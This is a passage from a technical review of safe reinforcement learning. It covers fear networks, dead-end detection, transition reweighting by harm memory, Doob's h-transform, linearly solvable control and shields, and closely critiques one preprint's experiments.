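where Q is the agent's estimate of future reward and μ sets the strength of the penalty. All k states count as full examples of danger. Looking further back therefore doesn't weaken the label on any of them, as sharing a capped signal among more nodes does in Hiremath's graphs.

The choice of k mattered. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the researchers first tried a small k, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the failing runs, F rose only during the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The researchers settled on k = 20. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which trains agents from recorded data, found something similar. With a one-step lookahead, its agents collected high reward but committed many violations. The best lookaheads on three tasks were 6, 14 and 14 steps.

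Lipton and colleagues also bound how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the average loss per step is at most με. In the toy problem they used μ = 40, so an ε of 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. In the Atari games they used μ = 0.5, and the same ε would allow a loss of only 0.005. The fear network raised scores in all three Atari games. It also reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents lost lives about as often as before. The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agents may have been sacrificing lives to score more points.

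Both the fear network and the scar can record a catastrophe only after it has happened. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by showing the agent a few short image sequences of dangerous behaviour. The agent receives a negative internal reward when its recent experience resembles them. The similarity threshold has much the same role as τ, and changing it produced a range of avoidant behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders.

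Another approach is to identify the point at which harm becomes unavoidable. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call a state a dead-end if every path from it leads to a bad ending, whatever the agent does. They note that a dead-end may come long before the bad ending, but the environment signals only the ending. Marking only the states just before the ending would be useless, as it was for the pole.

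Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for dead-ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They give a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The optimal value Q_D(s, a) of a treatment is then minus the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. In a dead-end every treatment has value −1. Their safety rule is

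π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

so a treatment that leads to death at least 80% of the time, even with the best care afterwards, may be chosen at most 20% of the time. A second value function estimates whether recovery is still reachable and serves as a check.

This handles delay better than a fixed buffer, because the value passes back through every step between a decision and its result. They estimate that 12% of the treatments given to patients who died reduced the chance of survival, in some cases a full day before death. These figures come from networks trained on past records, and no trial confirmed them. The networks also tend to overestimate values, which produces fewer false alarms but more missed dead-ends. A harm memory could use the same calculation to place its scars at the entrance to a dead-end. Accurate placement also protects the task return. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with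 Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) construct a boundary between safe and unsafe states because existing methods avoid too much and explore too little.

A record of harm stored inside the agent may be lost during further training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tests this with a robot arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and tipping it incurs a cost in every task. An agent trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits cost during each update, still tipped the mug much more when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned.

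The researchers' method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and resists changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It showed no such spike, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for constrained policy optimisation. An arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to tip the mug, so it is hard to tell how much of this safety came from memory. A variant that gave less protection to weights that had produced costly behaviour completed 79% of its tasks and had about five times the cost of Safe EWC. The costs varied so much between training runs that the exact ratios mean little.

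The paper recommends that future methods store safety constraints explicitly. A record in the environment would do this, because retraining the agent does not overwrite it. But the mug is placed at a new random position in every episode, so a record tied to a place on the table would mark where the mug was in an earlier episode. The record would instead have to define regions by the arm's position relative to the mug.

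## How reweighted transitions steer an agent away from harmful states

Traces and scars have no effect until the environment uses them to change where the agent ends up. In Hiremath's method, each possible next state x′ gets a weight that depends on the trace G and the scar H of its region:

ψ(x′) = max( ψ_min, exp(−w_G G − w_H H) )

The environment multiplies each original probability by this weight and then rescales:

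P(x′ | x, a) = P0(x′ | x, a) ψ(x′) / Z, where Z = Σ_y P0(y | x, a) ψ(y)

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The constants w_G and w_H, which Hiremath sets to 1 and 2, control how much each record counts. A region with no harm on record has weight 1, while a region with a scar of 1 and no trace has weight e^−2, about 0.135. The lower bound ψ_min keeps every weight above zero, so the environment never closes a region completely.

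### The effect on the odds of harm

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let p0 be the chance that the next state is harmful under P0, and p the chance under the reweighted kernel. Suppose that the least scarred harmful state still has a scar larger by d than the most scarred harmless one, and leave the traces and the lower bound aside for now. If h is the largest scar on a harmless state, every harmless state has a weight of at least exp(−wh), and every harmful state has a weight of at most exp(−w(h + d)), with w short for w_H. Both p and 1 − p contain the same divisor Z, which cancels when one is divided by the other. This leaves

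p / (1 − p) ≤ exp(−wd) × p0 / (1 − p0)

Hiremath calls this odds contraction. With w = 2 and d = 1, the odds of entering a harmful state fall by a factor of at least 7.4.

Hiremath proves the result for a kernel without the lower bound ψ_min, which the method uses. If ψ_min were 0.2, the smallest weight would be 0.2 instead of 0.135, and the odds would fall by a factor of only 5. If ψ_min were 0.01, increasing a scar beyond 2.3 would not reduce the weight further. A scar growing by 0.01 per step, the fastest rate under the published settings, would reach 2.3 after about 230 steps of growth.

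The proof also assumes that the traces are the same everywhere. Suppose the environment has assigned harm to the wrong region, so that a harmless state has a trace of 0.5 and the harmful one has none. The factor is then exp(−2 + 0.5), or 0.22, instead of 0.135. This difference is unlikely to matter at the start of a second exposure, when the old traces have faded almost to nothing. Traces that later form on harmful regions strengthen the steering effect.

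The condition on the scars is harder to meet because it covers every harmful state, including any that has never caused recorded harm. Such a state has no scar, so if even one exists, there is no gap and the bound doesn't apply. Hiremath reports that the odds during the second exposure averaged 0.41 times their original value. With w = 2 and no traces, a uniform scar gap of about 0.45 would produce that figure.

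### Back to the junction

With a scar of 1 on the spill zone at the robot's junction and none on the goal, the odds of a spill on the short route fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, to 0.058, a probability of about 0.055. The short route's return rises from 6 to −1 + 10 × 0.945, or about 8.5, while the long route's return stays at 5.

So the robot still takes the risky route, and it now has a stronger reason to. Reweighting makes the route safer, and this robot loses its reward when it spills, so the safer route is also more profitable. This can defeat a penalty that used to work:

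| Measure during training | Value of short route to the robot | Route taken | Chance of spill | Chance if the kernel reverts to P0 and the policy is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | short | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 4 | 4.8 | long | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 8.5 | short | 0.055 | 0.3 |
| Reweighting and penalty of 4 | 8.2 | short | 0.055 | 0.3 |
| Barrier | closed | long | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 4 kept the robot off the short route entirely. With reweighting added, the robot returns to that route unless the penalty exceeds about 63. Hiremath's method combines reweighting with penalties on traces and new scars, using multipliers that adjust during training. At the junction, a multiplier could reach 63 only if the budget were below 0.055 spills per run.

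The last column matters because someone may switch the reweighting off, by mistake or during a software update. A robot trained with reweighting never learned to take the long route, so the full danger returns at once. Similarly, in Hiremath's experiment, the re-amplification gain was 0.91 when the reweighting was off during the second exposure only, compared with 0.33 when it was on.

Even with reweighting, the robot has a 0.055 chance of a spill in each run, which gives it a 68% chance of at least one spill over twenty independent runs.

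### What would have to change in the warehouse

One way to sample exactly from the formula's new probabilities is to draw a next state from P0, accept it with probability ψ, and otherwise draw again. At the junction, this takes 1.35 draws on average.

The procedure works only if the environment can reject a sampled outcome before it takes effect. A recommender can sample a video, reject it and sample another before the user sees anything. A warehouse controller can do the same with a route before assigning it. If the spill probability of 0.3 comes from a dispatch program that sends 30% of short trips through the wet bay, a programmer can reduce it to 0.055 by adding the weights to the program.

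If the robot skids on oil, however, there is nothing to redraw, so setting w to 2 has no effect. The operator has to intervene physically, for example by fitting a guide rail, and then measure how often the robot still ends up in the spill.

Hiremath gives control over access to zones as an example of a suitable intervention in a warehouse. But a gate in front of the wet bay doesn't carry out the formula either, because it leaves the robot waiting at the gate. That outcome had zero probability under P0, and the formula moves all the probability taken from the spill to the goal. The gate has nearly the same effect as the formula if a stopped robot can back out and try again. If the gate stops robots at the rate the weights require and each new attempt subtracts 1 from the return, the short route is worth 8.1 instead of 8.5.

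### When the weights cancel

Scars change transitions only when the states that the agent might enter next have different scars. If the region map puts the goal and the spill zone in the same aisle, both have the same scar. Every term in Z then contains the same weight, which cancels in the division, so P equals P0 and the chance of a spill stays at 0.3 however large the scar becomes.

The lower bound can remove those differences. Suppose one exit leads to a region with a scar of 3, the other to a region with a scar of 5, and ψ_min is 0.01. Both weights would otherwise be below 0.01, so the bound raises both to 0.01 and they cancel. Without the bound, the odds of entering the worse region would have fallen by a factor of 55. Since permanent scars never shrink, the weights of all regions that keep causing harm may eventually fall to the bound, and reweighting then no longer steers the agent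 towards the less harmful ones.

In a cascade, whether the weights cancel depends on what counts as a next state. If an active node had to pass its activity to exactly one neighbour, and all the neighbours had equal scars, the weights would cancel. In Hiremath's graphs, active nodes activate each neighbour independently, so each neighbour can also stay inactive. Inactivity is an unscarred alternative, so the scars lower the chance of each activation. But the published formula assigns each next state to a single region, and the next state of a cascade is a whole set of active nodes, so anyone who implements the method must decide how to weight a set.

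Reweighting also changes nothing when every possible next state is harmful, because no harmless state can receive the probability that the weights remove. The same limit applies to a related family of control problems. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) notes that, in these problems, a system that is deterministic without control remains deterministic with it.

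Reweighting also helps little when harm is nearly certain. Hiremath proves a lower limit on the chance of a safe outcome, but the proof assumes that P0 already gives a safe outcome some minimum chance. If that minimum is 1%, a scar gap of 1 with w = 2 guarantees only about a 7% chance of safety. The weights would have to reduce the odds of harm by a factor of 99 to make safety as likely as harm.

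### Looking more than one step ahead

The weights depend only on the states the agent might enter next. Suppose a robot at a fork enters corridor A or corridor B with probability 0.5 each. Corridor A always leads to the spill zone next, and corridor B always leads to the goal. Only the spill zone has a scar, so the probabilities at the fork stay at 0.5. In corridor A, the robot is certain to enter the spill zone next, so reweighting has no effect there either. The robot therefore enters the spill zone in half of its runs, no matter how large the scar is.

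Corridor A is a dead-end as Fatemi and colleagues define the term. A scar at its entrance would solve the problem, but the rule places scars where the harm occurs instead.

Hiremath argues that the reduction in odds compounds when a cascade must enter harmful states repeatedly before it does much damage. This is right if each of those steps has a harmless alternative. For example, if three harmful steps each have probability 0.3 before reweighting, the chance of taking all three in a row falls from 0.027 to about 0.00016. In corridor A, there is no reduction to compound.

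A construction named after the mathematician Joseph Doob avoids this blindness. Fix the agent's policy, so that the kernel depends only on the current state, and let h(x) be the probability that the agent, starting from x under P0, never meets harm. Doob's h-transform is

P_h(x′ | x) = P0(x′ | x) h(x′) / h(x)

This has the same form as Hiremath's rule, with h in place of ψ. The probabilities sum to one because the chance of staying safe from x is the average of the chances from the possible next states. h is 0 for corridor A, 1 for corridor B and 0.5 for the fork. The probability of entering A from the fork is therefore 0, and the probability of entering B is 0.5 × 1/0.5, or 1.

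The transformed process behaves exactly as the original would if one kept only the runs that stayed safe. *Homework problem*, an exercise on the transform, gives the version that fits a robot with a task. In that version, the process is sure to reach one of two sets of states eventually, and h is the chance of reaching one before the other, such as the goal before the spill.

If a process runs forever and always has some chance of harm, its chance of staying safe forever may be zero from every state. Then h is zero everywhere and the formula divides by zero. *Non-colliding space-time inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) handles this problem for several random walkers that must never collide by requiring them to avoid collision up to a finite time, then letting that time grow without limit.

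*Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity* (2019) describes the corresponding transform for a process confined to a finite set of safe states. The transform replaces h with a positive function φ. Summing P0(x′ | x) φ(x′) over the safe next states x′ gives β φ(x), where β is a constant below 1. The new probability of moving from x to x′ is P0(x′ | x) φ(x′) / (β φ(x)).

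Suppose a robot moves between a far bay and a near bay. From the far bay, it stays or moves to the near bay with probability 0.5 each. From the near bay, it returns to the far bay with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.2 and slides into a spill with probability 0.3. Here β is 0.872, and φ is 1 for the far bay and 0.744 for the near bay.

| Transition | P0 | Scar of 1 on the spill only | Transform for permanent safety |
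|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Far to near | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Near to far | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Near to near | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Near to spill | 0.3 | 0.055 | 0 |

The scar changes only the row of choices next to the spill, while the transform makes the robot less likely to leave the far bay in the first place.

The transform needs much more information than the scar, which needs only a record of past incidents. To use the transform, someone must know P0, the harmful states and the agent's policy, and must recompute h whenever the policy changes. (Shields use a similar backward calculation, but to find the states from which the agent can remain safe.) The physical problem of the skidding robot is also worse for the transform, because it requires the chance of a skid to be exactly zero.

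### The price of changing the kernel

Hiremath's rule without the lower bound is also the answer to an optimisation problem. Let u be any distribution over next states, and let q(x′) be w_G G + w_H H, the combined record of harm at x′. Now choose u to minimise

Σ u(x′) q(x′) + KL(u ‖ P0), where KL(u ‖ P0) = Σ u(x′) log( u(x′) / P0(x′) )

The first term is the expected scar cost, including any trace. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far u departs from the original kernel and is zero only when the two are equal. Rewriting the expression in terms of the reweighted kernel P gives KL(u ‖ P) − log Z. Since Z doesn't depend on u, the minimum is at u = P.

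At the junction, with the scar of 1 and w = 2, the sum of expected scar cost and divergence is 0.6 if the kernel is left unchanged, all of it scar cost. Removing the spill completely gives a sum of 0.357, all of it divergence. The reweighted kernel has the lowest sum, 0.300, of which 0.110 is scar cost and 0.191 is divergence.

The divergence term keeps the reweighting moderate. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that a controller that could choose transition probabilities without this penalty would put all the probability on the state with the lowest cost. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives the divergence an explicit scale, and halving that scale has the same effect on the weights as doubling w. The lower bound ψ_min also moderates the reweighting, because it is equivalent to capping the cost q at −log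 ψ_min.

The rule makes the smallest change to the transition probabilities without considering the task reward, so a different change may preserve more of that reward. If the only profitable aisle in a warehouse has recorded harm, the rule diverts traffic from it as readily as from an empty aisle with the same record.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies the same trade-off over many steps. The agent chooses the transition probabilities directly, minimizing a state cost plus the divergence from the "passive" dynamics, which are those of the system without control. In the paper's simplest example, a fair coin has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the optimal bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. Hiremath's formula gives the same number when w_H H is 1, because a single toss has no later steps to consider.

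With a future, Todorov's optimal probabilities are proportional to P0(x′ | x) z(x′), where z solves

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_y P0(y | x) z(y)

The factor exp(−q(x)) is Hiremath's unclipped weight, and the sum accounts for everything that may happen afterwards. The equation is linear in z, so such problems are called linearly solvable. If the spill has a cost of 2 and nothing else has a cost, z is 0.135 for both the spill and corridor A, which leads only to the spill. The chance of entering A at the fork then falls from 0.5 to 0.12, while Hiremath's rule leaves it at 0.5.

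Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) show that z(x) is the average of exp(−total cost) over uncontrolled runs from x, which links his problem to the h-transform. If the cost of harm grows without limit, a run contributes 0 to the average if it meets harm and 1 if it doesn't, so z becomes h, the probability of never meeting harm. *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015) develops the connection between conditioning and control more generally. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) uses the h-transform to steer a generative model towards high-reward outputs.

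This calculation could be practical for a platform in some cases. Todorov solved a shortest-path problem on a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with ordinary dynamic programming. A single robot moving between locations is a problem of that kind. A cascade is much harder because the equation has one unknown for every state, and 250 nodes can have 2^250 states, one for each possible set of active nodes.

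The environment could also learn z from experience, without a model of P0. After each observed transition from x to x′, it would move its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(−q(x)) z(x′), so a scar would gradually spread back to the entrance of corridor A. Todorov's basic version of this rule needs transitions from the uncontrolled system. Once reweighting begins, the environment has to multiply each update by P0(x′ | x)/P(x′ | x) to correct for the changed transition probabilities.

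### How much return a fixed policy can lose

Let m be the probability mass that reweighting moves, meaning the total it takes from some next states and gives to others:

m = ½ Σ |P(x′ | x, a) − P0(x′ | x, a)|

On the short route, m is 0.3 − 0.055, or 0.245. For a single step, the expected return can change by at most m times the difference in value between the best and worst next states. At the junction, this limit is 0.245 × 10 = 2.45, and the expected return rises by that amount, from 6 to 8.45.

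Whatever the original probabilities, m is at most (1 − √r)/(1 + √r), where r is the smallest weight divided by the largest. With weights of 0.135 and 1, at most 46% of the probability can move in one step. A ψ_min of 0.01 would raise that limit to 82%.

Over many steps, the changes accumulate. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare one policy in two environments with different transition rules. If at most a mass m moves at each step, the distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − m)^t after t steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in expected return over T steps is therefore at most

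T − (1 − (1 − m)^T) / m

An older bound, m T(T − 1)/2, counts the same mass as moved again and again, and can exceed the largest return possible.

| Mass moved per step | Steps, also the largest possible return | Largest change in return | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.245 | 10 | 6.2 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 106 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 401 | 1,248 |

Lobel and Parr show that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. In their worst case, an agent earns 1 per step in one state but has a small chance at each step of moving to a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. Reweighting could come close to this case if false complaints had scarred a profitable bay but not a neighbouring trap. Hiremath's exposures last 500 steps. Over that many steps, even a 1% shift per step could in principle reduce the return by 80% of the largest possible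 return, so only an experiment can show the actual loss.

The change is zero if reweighting moves no probability mass in any state the policy visits, which happens when the next states have equal weights or when only one next state is possible. It is also zero if mass moves only between next states that have the same value under the policy, for example when a robot is diverted from one aisle to an equally short one.

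These bounds apply to a fixed policy. If a robot learns its policy in one environment and works in the other, Lobel and Parr show that its shortfall from the best possible return is at most twice these bounds. At the junction there is no shortfall, because the short route has the higher task return with or without the reweighting.

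## What the experiments on harm memory show

Hiremath tested harm memory only in simulation, on networks of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 nodes. Each node has three to five outgoing links. Every link has its own probability of passing activity along. These probabilities average 2/7 before Hiremath rescales them to make cascades comparable across network sizes.

There are 20 possible triggers, and each tends to start activity at its own set of nodes. The agent can inject the trigger aggressively, moderately or conservatively. This choice changes where activity starts. Harm registers 50 steps after its cause. Each agent trains for two million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. Hiremath then freezes the policy and runs the two-exposure test 20 times on each of 10 randomly generated graphs.

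### The methods and their scores

The simplest agent trains on reward alone. A second agent is also penalized for delayed harm, and the training algorithm passes those penalties back to the actions that came before them. A third receives the same penalties but has a recurrent network that takes in its last 50 observations. All three act under the original kernel P0, so by the no-go theorem they should score about 1 whatever they have learned, which makes their scores a useful check on the simulator.

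The shield simulates the next 100 steps and blocks an action if the expected activity among sensitive nodes exceeds a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the shield kept only 65% of the return, so Hiremath also tuned the threshold on separate episodes until the shield's return matched the reweighting agent's. The PM-ST policy takes the traces and scars as input and receives the same penalties as the reweighting agent, but acts under P0. Hiremath also tested the reweighting agent with reweighting on throughout, and again with it off only during the second exposure.

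These are the results for 250 nodes, as means and standard deviations. The return covers only the second exposure and is given as a fraction of the reward-only agent's return in that exposure.

| Method | Peak reach (RAG) | Total reach (AUC-R) | Sensitive reach (SM-R) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 ± 0.14 | 1.05 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| Delayed costs | 1.01 ± 0.11 | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.97 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
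| Delayed costs, recurrent network | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.04 |
| Shield, matched on return | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| PM-ST (reads the records) | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.09 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Reweighting | 0.33 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| Reweighting, off in second exposure | 0.91 ± 0.13 | 0.93 ± 0.12 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |

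The gap of 0.65 between reweighting and PM-ST has a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.73. The interval's width is consistent with treating the ten graphs, rather than the 200 episodes, as independent samples. This is more cautious because episodes on the same graph share its peculiarities.

Hiremath gives no such table for the other network sizes, but claims that replay falls by 67 to 83% across the experiments while the agent keeps 78 to 91% of its utility. A fall of 83% would mean a gain of about 0.17, half the lowest figure in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Hiremath gives the same 78 to 91% range for task activity, such as how often the agent injects a trigger, which is different from return.

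Scars that fade slowly gave a gain of 0.38. Hiremath also varied the scar strength w_H from 0.5 to 4.0 and the rate of scarring from 0.01 to 0.1. Stronger scars lowered the gain, but beyond a strength of about 2.5 the further improvement was small and the loss of return outweighed it. The lower bound ψ_min may partly explain this, since it stops large scars from having any further effect, but Hiremath doesn't give its value. One limited version reweighted only the most probable destinations, and another reweighted only the area around the sensitive nodes. Hiremath reports that both still suppressed replay, but gives no figures.

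### Switching the reweighting off

The best evidence in the paper is the switch-off test, which compares two versions with the same trained policy and, at the start of the second exposure, the same kind of record from the first. The environment uses that record to change transitions in only one of them. Switching the reweighting off raises the gain from 0.33 to 0.91, which closes 89% of the gap to PM-ST. So the reweighting causes most of the suppression in this simulation.

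The odds of activity entering sensitive nodes also fell with reweighting on, averaging 0.41 times their original value, but stayed near the original value with it off. The factor of 0.41 implies a scar gap of about 0.45. Under the published settings, a sensitive node would build up that gap after about 60 steps of harm signals, provided no more than ten sensitive nodes were active at once.

Hiremath also finds a correlation of 0.87 between this odds ratio and the re-amplification gain across runs. If the runs come from several methods, the correlation may reflect little more than the difference between two clusters, with reweighted runs low on both measures and the others near 1 on both.

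The total reach with reweighting off is harder to explain. Reweighting is on during the first exposure, so scars that form early should shrink the rest of that cascade. The second exposure, with reweighting off, should then produce more activity than the first. For example, suppose the first exposure has an average activity of 1 and the scars take full effect halfway through. If the second half runs at 0.36, the level of a fully scarred exposure, the first half must run at 1.64. A second exposure without reweighting should also run at about 1.64, but the reported figure is 0.93.

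The figures would be consistent if nearly all the activity occurred in roughly the first 60 steps of each exposure, before scars could form. A burst of that length would also leave scars of roughly the size that the odds ratio implies. But Hiremath mentions reach curves that show sustained propagation among ordinary nodes, which seems inconsistent with a short burst.

Another possibility is that the agent injects less when it sees scars. The reweighting agent sees them because Hiremath trains it on the traces, the scars and the visible state. Hiremath defines a measure of how much an agent's choices shift between exposures, and reports that the measure stays near zero for the methods that act under P0. The paper gives no value for the reweighting agent, where the measure would be most useful.

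### Where the lost return went

The reweighting agent keeps 82% of the return and PM-ST keeps 96%. Reweighting during the second exposure can't explain the agent's loss, because the return is measured only over that exposure and stays at 0.82 when Hiremath switches the reweighting off there. Hiremath nevertheless attributes the loss to the reweighting.

The policy could be responsible for the unchanged return. An agent that trains under reweighting may learn to inject in a less profitable way and, once frozen, would keep doing so after reweighting is switched off. But total reach rises from 0.36 to 0.93 while the return stays the same, so under this explanation the return must hardly depend on how far activity spreads. That would be strange in a model of a platform where, by Hiremath's own account, harmful content brings short-term engagement. A copying error between two neighbouring rows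 would also explain the identical figures.

Hiremath never defines the reward function, though a definition might settle the question. The function appears only as r(x, a), a reward that depends on the state and the action. Readers can't tell whether the agent earns its reward from activity among ordinary nodes, from activity among sensitive nodes, or just from injecting triggers, so they can't tell what a loss of 18% would mean to a platform.

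### A shield that should have scored 1

The shield's gain of 0.78 conflicts with the theorem, which predicts about 1 for a shield whose rule stays the same, and Hiremath describes no record of past harm that could change the rule. If the ten graphs are the independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The same calculation for the switch-off result gives 0.82 to 1.00, so the 0.91 may not differ from 1 at all.)

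The shield may have carried something over from the first exposure that Hiremath doesn't mention. Or Hiremath may have divided the shield's second peak by the first peak of an unshielded agent, in which case the 0.78 would measure ordinary prevention of harm and would not be comparable with the rest of the table. Hiremath gives the details of the tuning in an appendix.

This anomaly probably doesn't undermine the main result. Any hidden difference between the exposures that also affected the reweighting agent should have shown up in the switch-off test, where that agent's gain was only 0.09 below 1. But the anomaly makes the comparison between reweighting and shielding unreliable, and a platform choosing between them would need that comparison. Hiremath adds that the shield needs a lot of simulation while it runs, but again gives no figure.

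### Could a policy have used the memory?

PM-ST's gain of 0.98 is meant to show that reading a record of harm is not enough and that the environment must also change in response to it. That conclusion holds only if the experiment was a fair test of whether PM-ST could use the record.

PM-ST had only three actions, all of them ways of injecting a trigger. It could perhaps have injected less after observing scars, but it could not stop activity from passing to a particular node. The reweighted environment can do that at every scarred node and at every step, so the comparison partly reflects how much control each method has, not just where the memory is kept. PM-ST also observed only summaries of the active nodes, such as their number and spread, so it had the locations of the scars but not of the active nodes near them.

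PM-ST's training may also have been a problem. Hiremath doesn't say whether training runs included a trigger that returned after a quiet period. If every run started with blank records, PM-ST could not have learned what a scar at the start of a run meant.

Another useful comparison would be a fixed throttle, which gives every sensitive node a low weight from the first step. The simulator could do this because its harm signal already counts those nodes. The throttle would score about 1 on the replay test, but it would also prevent much of the first cascade. The best argument for a memory is that real platforms often don't know in advance which content will turn out to be harmful. The experiment doesn't show how much a platform loses by having to wait for the first cascade.

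### How far the suppression spread

The table suggests that the suppression extended to ordinary nodes as well as sensitive ones, although Hiremath describes it as localized. Sensitive reach fell to 31% of its first-exposure level, and total reach fell to 36%. If sensitive nodes produced a fifth of the activity in the first exposure, about their share of the nodes, then activity among ordinary nodes fell to roughly 37% of its first-exposure level. Ordinary activity could have stayed the same only if sensitive nodes had produced about 93% of all activity in the first exposure.

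Ordinary nodes, which never receive scars, may have lost activity because the sensitive nodes stopped passing it on to them. Before rescaling, an active node activates about 4 × 2/7 = 1.14 others on average, barely enough to keep a cascade going. If the scars closed a random fifth of the nodes, that number would fall to 0.91 and cascades would tend to die out everywhere. On a network where each active node activated three others, closing a fifth would reduce the number to 2.4, and cascades would keep growing. This calculation is rough because the sensitive nodes are a connected group, not a random fifth. Still, the suppression might be much weaker for content that spreads more easily.

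Scars in the wrong places might also have worked almost as well. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) includes a control that could test this. It studies a planner that gets stuck and a memory that makes it avoid states it has already visited. The researchers continued each of 160 stuck moments in three ways, under the ordinary cost, with the memory, and with a random cost, using identical starting states and random seeds. The memory multiplied the odds of reaching the goal by 2.8. The random cost lowered success, although it reordered the candidate plans more often than the memory did, so the benefit came from the content of the memory and not from the disturbance. Hiremath does not report the equivalent test, which would shuffle the scars among the nodes before the second exposure.

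### What a replication would need

Anyone rebuilding the simulator would have to guess how it applies the weights to a whole set of active nodes. It probably changed each activation separately. If it had treated the neighbours as alternatives and rescaled among them, scars would have pushed activity towards ordinary nodes, and total reach would have been unlikely to fall by 64%. Even with separate changes, a link with probability 2/7 and a weight of 0.41 would end up at 0.14 if the simulator rescaled between activation and no activation, or at 0.12 if it only multiplied.

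Hiremath also gives no rule for when an active node becomes inactive or for which nodes are linked. Reweighting cut the cascade's "containment radius" from 16.9 hops to 8.4, but the first figure is hard to explain without knowing how the nodes are linked. In a random network of 250 nodes with about four outgoing links each, the shortest path between two nodes rarely takes more than about ten hops. Perhaps the links mostly join nearby nodes, or the radius measures something other than the shortest path.

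The paper is a preprint by a single author, Hiremath, who lists affiliations with Visvesvaraya Technological University in Belagavi, India, and the Aliens on Earth Autonomous Research Group. One reference still has "TODO" in place of the venue and a note to verify the citation before submission. The paper refers to appendices for the ordinary Lagrangian baseline, the limited versions of reweighting and the reach curves, but does not include them or link to any code. No later version, independent replication or published critique seems to have appeared.

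Another preprint from April 2026, *The Hiremath Early Detection (HED) Score* (Hiremath, 2026), follows a similar plan. It introduces a measure of how early a detector detects a change, along with a detector suited to it, which scores 0.0643 against 0.0132 for a standard method. One of its proofs is meant to show that adding a constant to a detector's output never affects the score, but it is mistaken because the output can't exceed 1. If the output is already 1 after the change, the constant raises only the baseline, and the score falls.

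The no-go theorem for harm memory does not have this flaw. Readers can check it by hand, but they would need the code or a much fuller description of the simulator to check the table.

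## Shields and limits on reachable states

Hiremath's scars make a region harder to enter after something has gone wrong there. A shield instead uses a model of the environment to block dangerous actions before any harm occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues, who brought shields into reinforcement learning, set two requirements, restated in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). A shield must make every policy safe, and it must leave a policy unchanged if it is already safe.

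Like the action filter at the junction, a shield changes the kernel that the learned policy faces. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the shield permits in state s. If it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one chosen at random, the kernel becomes

P(s′ | s, a) = P0(s′ | s, a) if a is in A(s)

P(s′ | s, a) = the average of P0(s′ | s, a′) over all a′ in A(s) otherwise

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) defines the shielded environment this way and changes the reward function so that the agent receives the reward for the replacement action.

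### Working backwards from the spill

The difficult part is finding A(s), because an action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable later. Take a warehouse floor of eight cells:

| a | b | c | goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | e | f | spill |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it drives into a wall. Cells e and f hold a conveyor belt, which carries the robot one cell to the right at each step, whatever the robot tries to do. The belt does no damage itself, but it ends in the spill, so it is a dead-end as Fatemi and colleagues define the term.

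The calculation starts with every harmless state and repeatedly discards those from which the robot cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = all states except the harmful ones

W_{k+1} = the states in W_k that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in W_k

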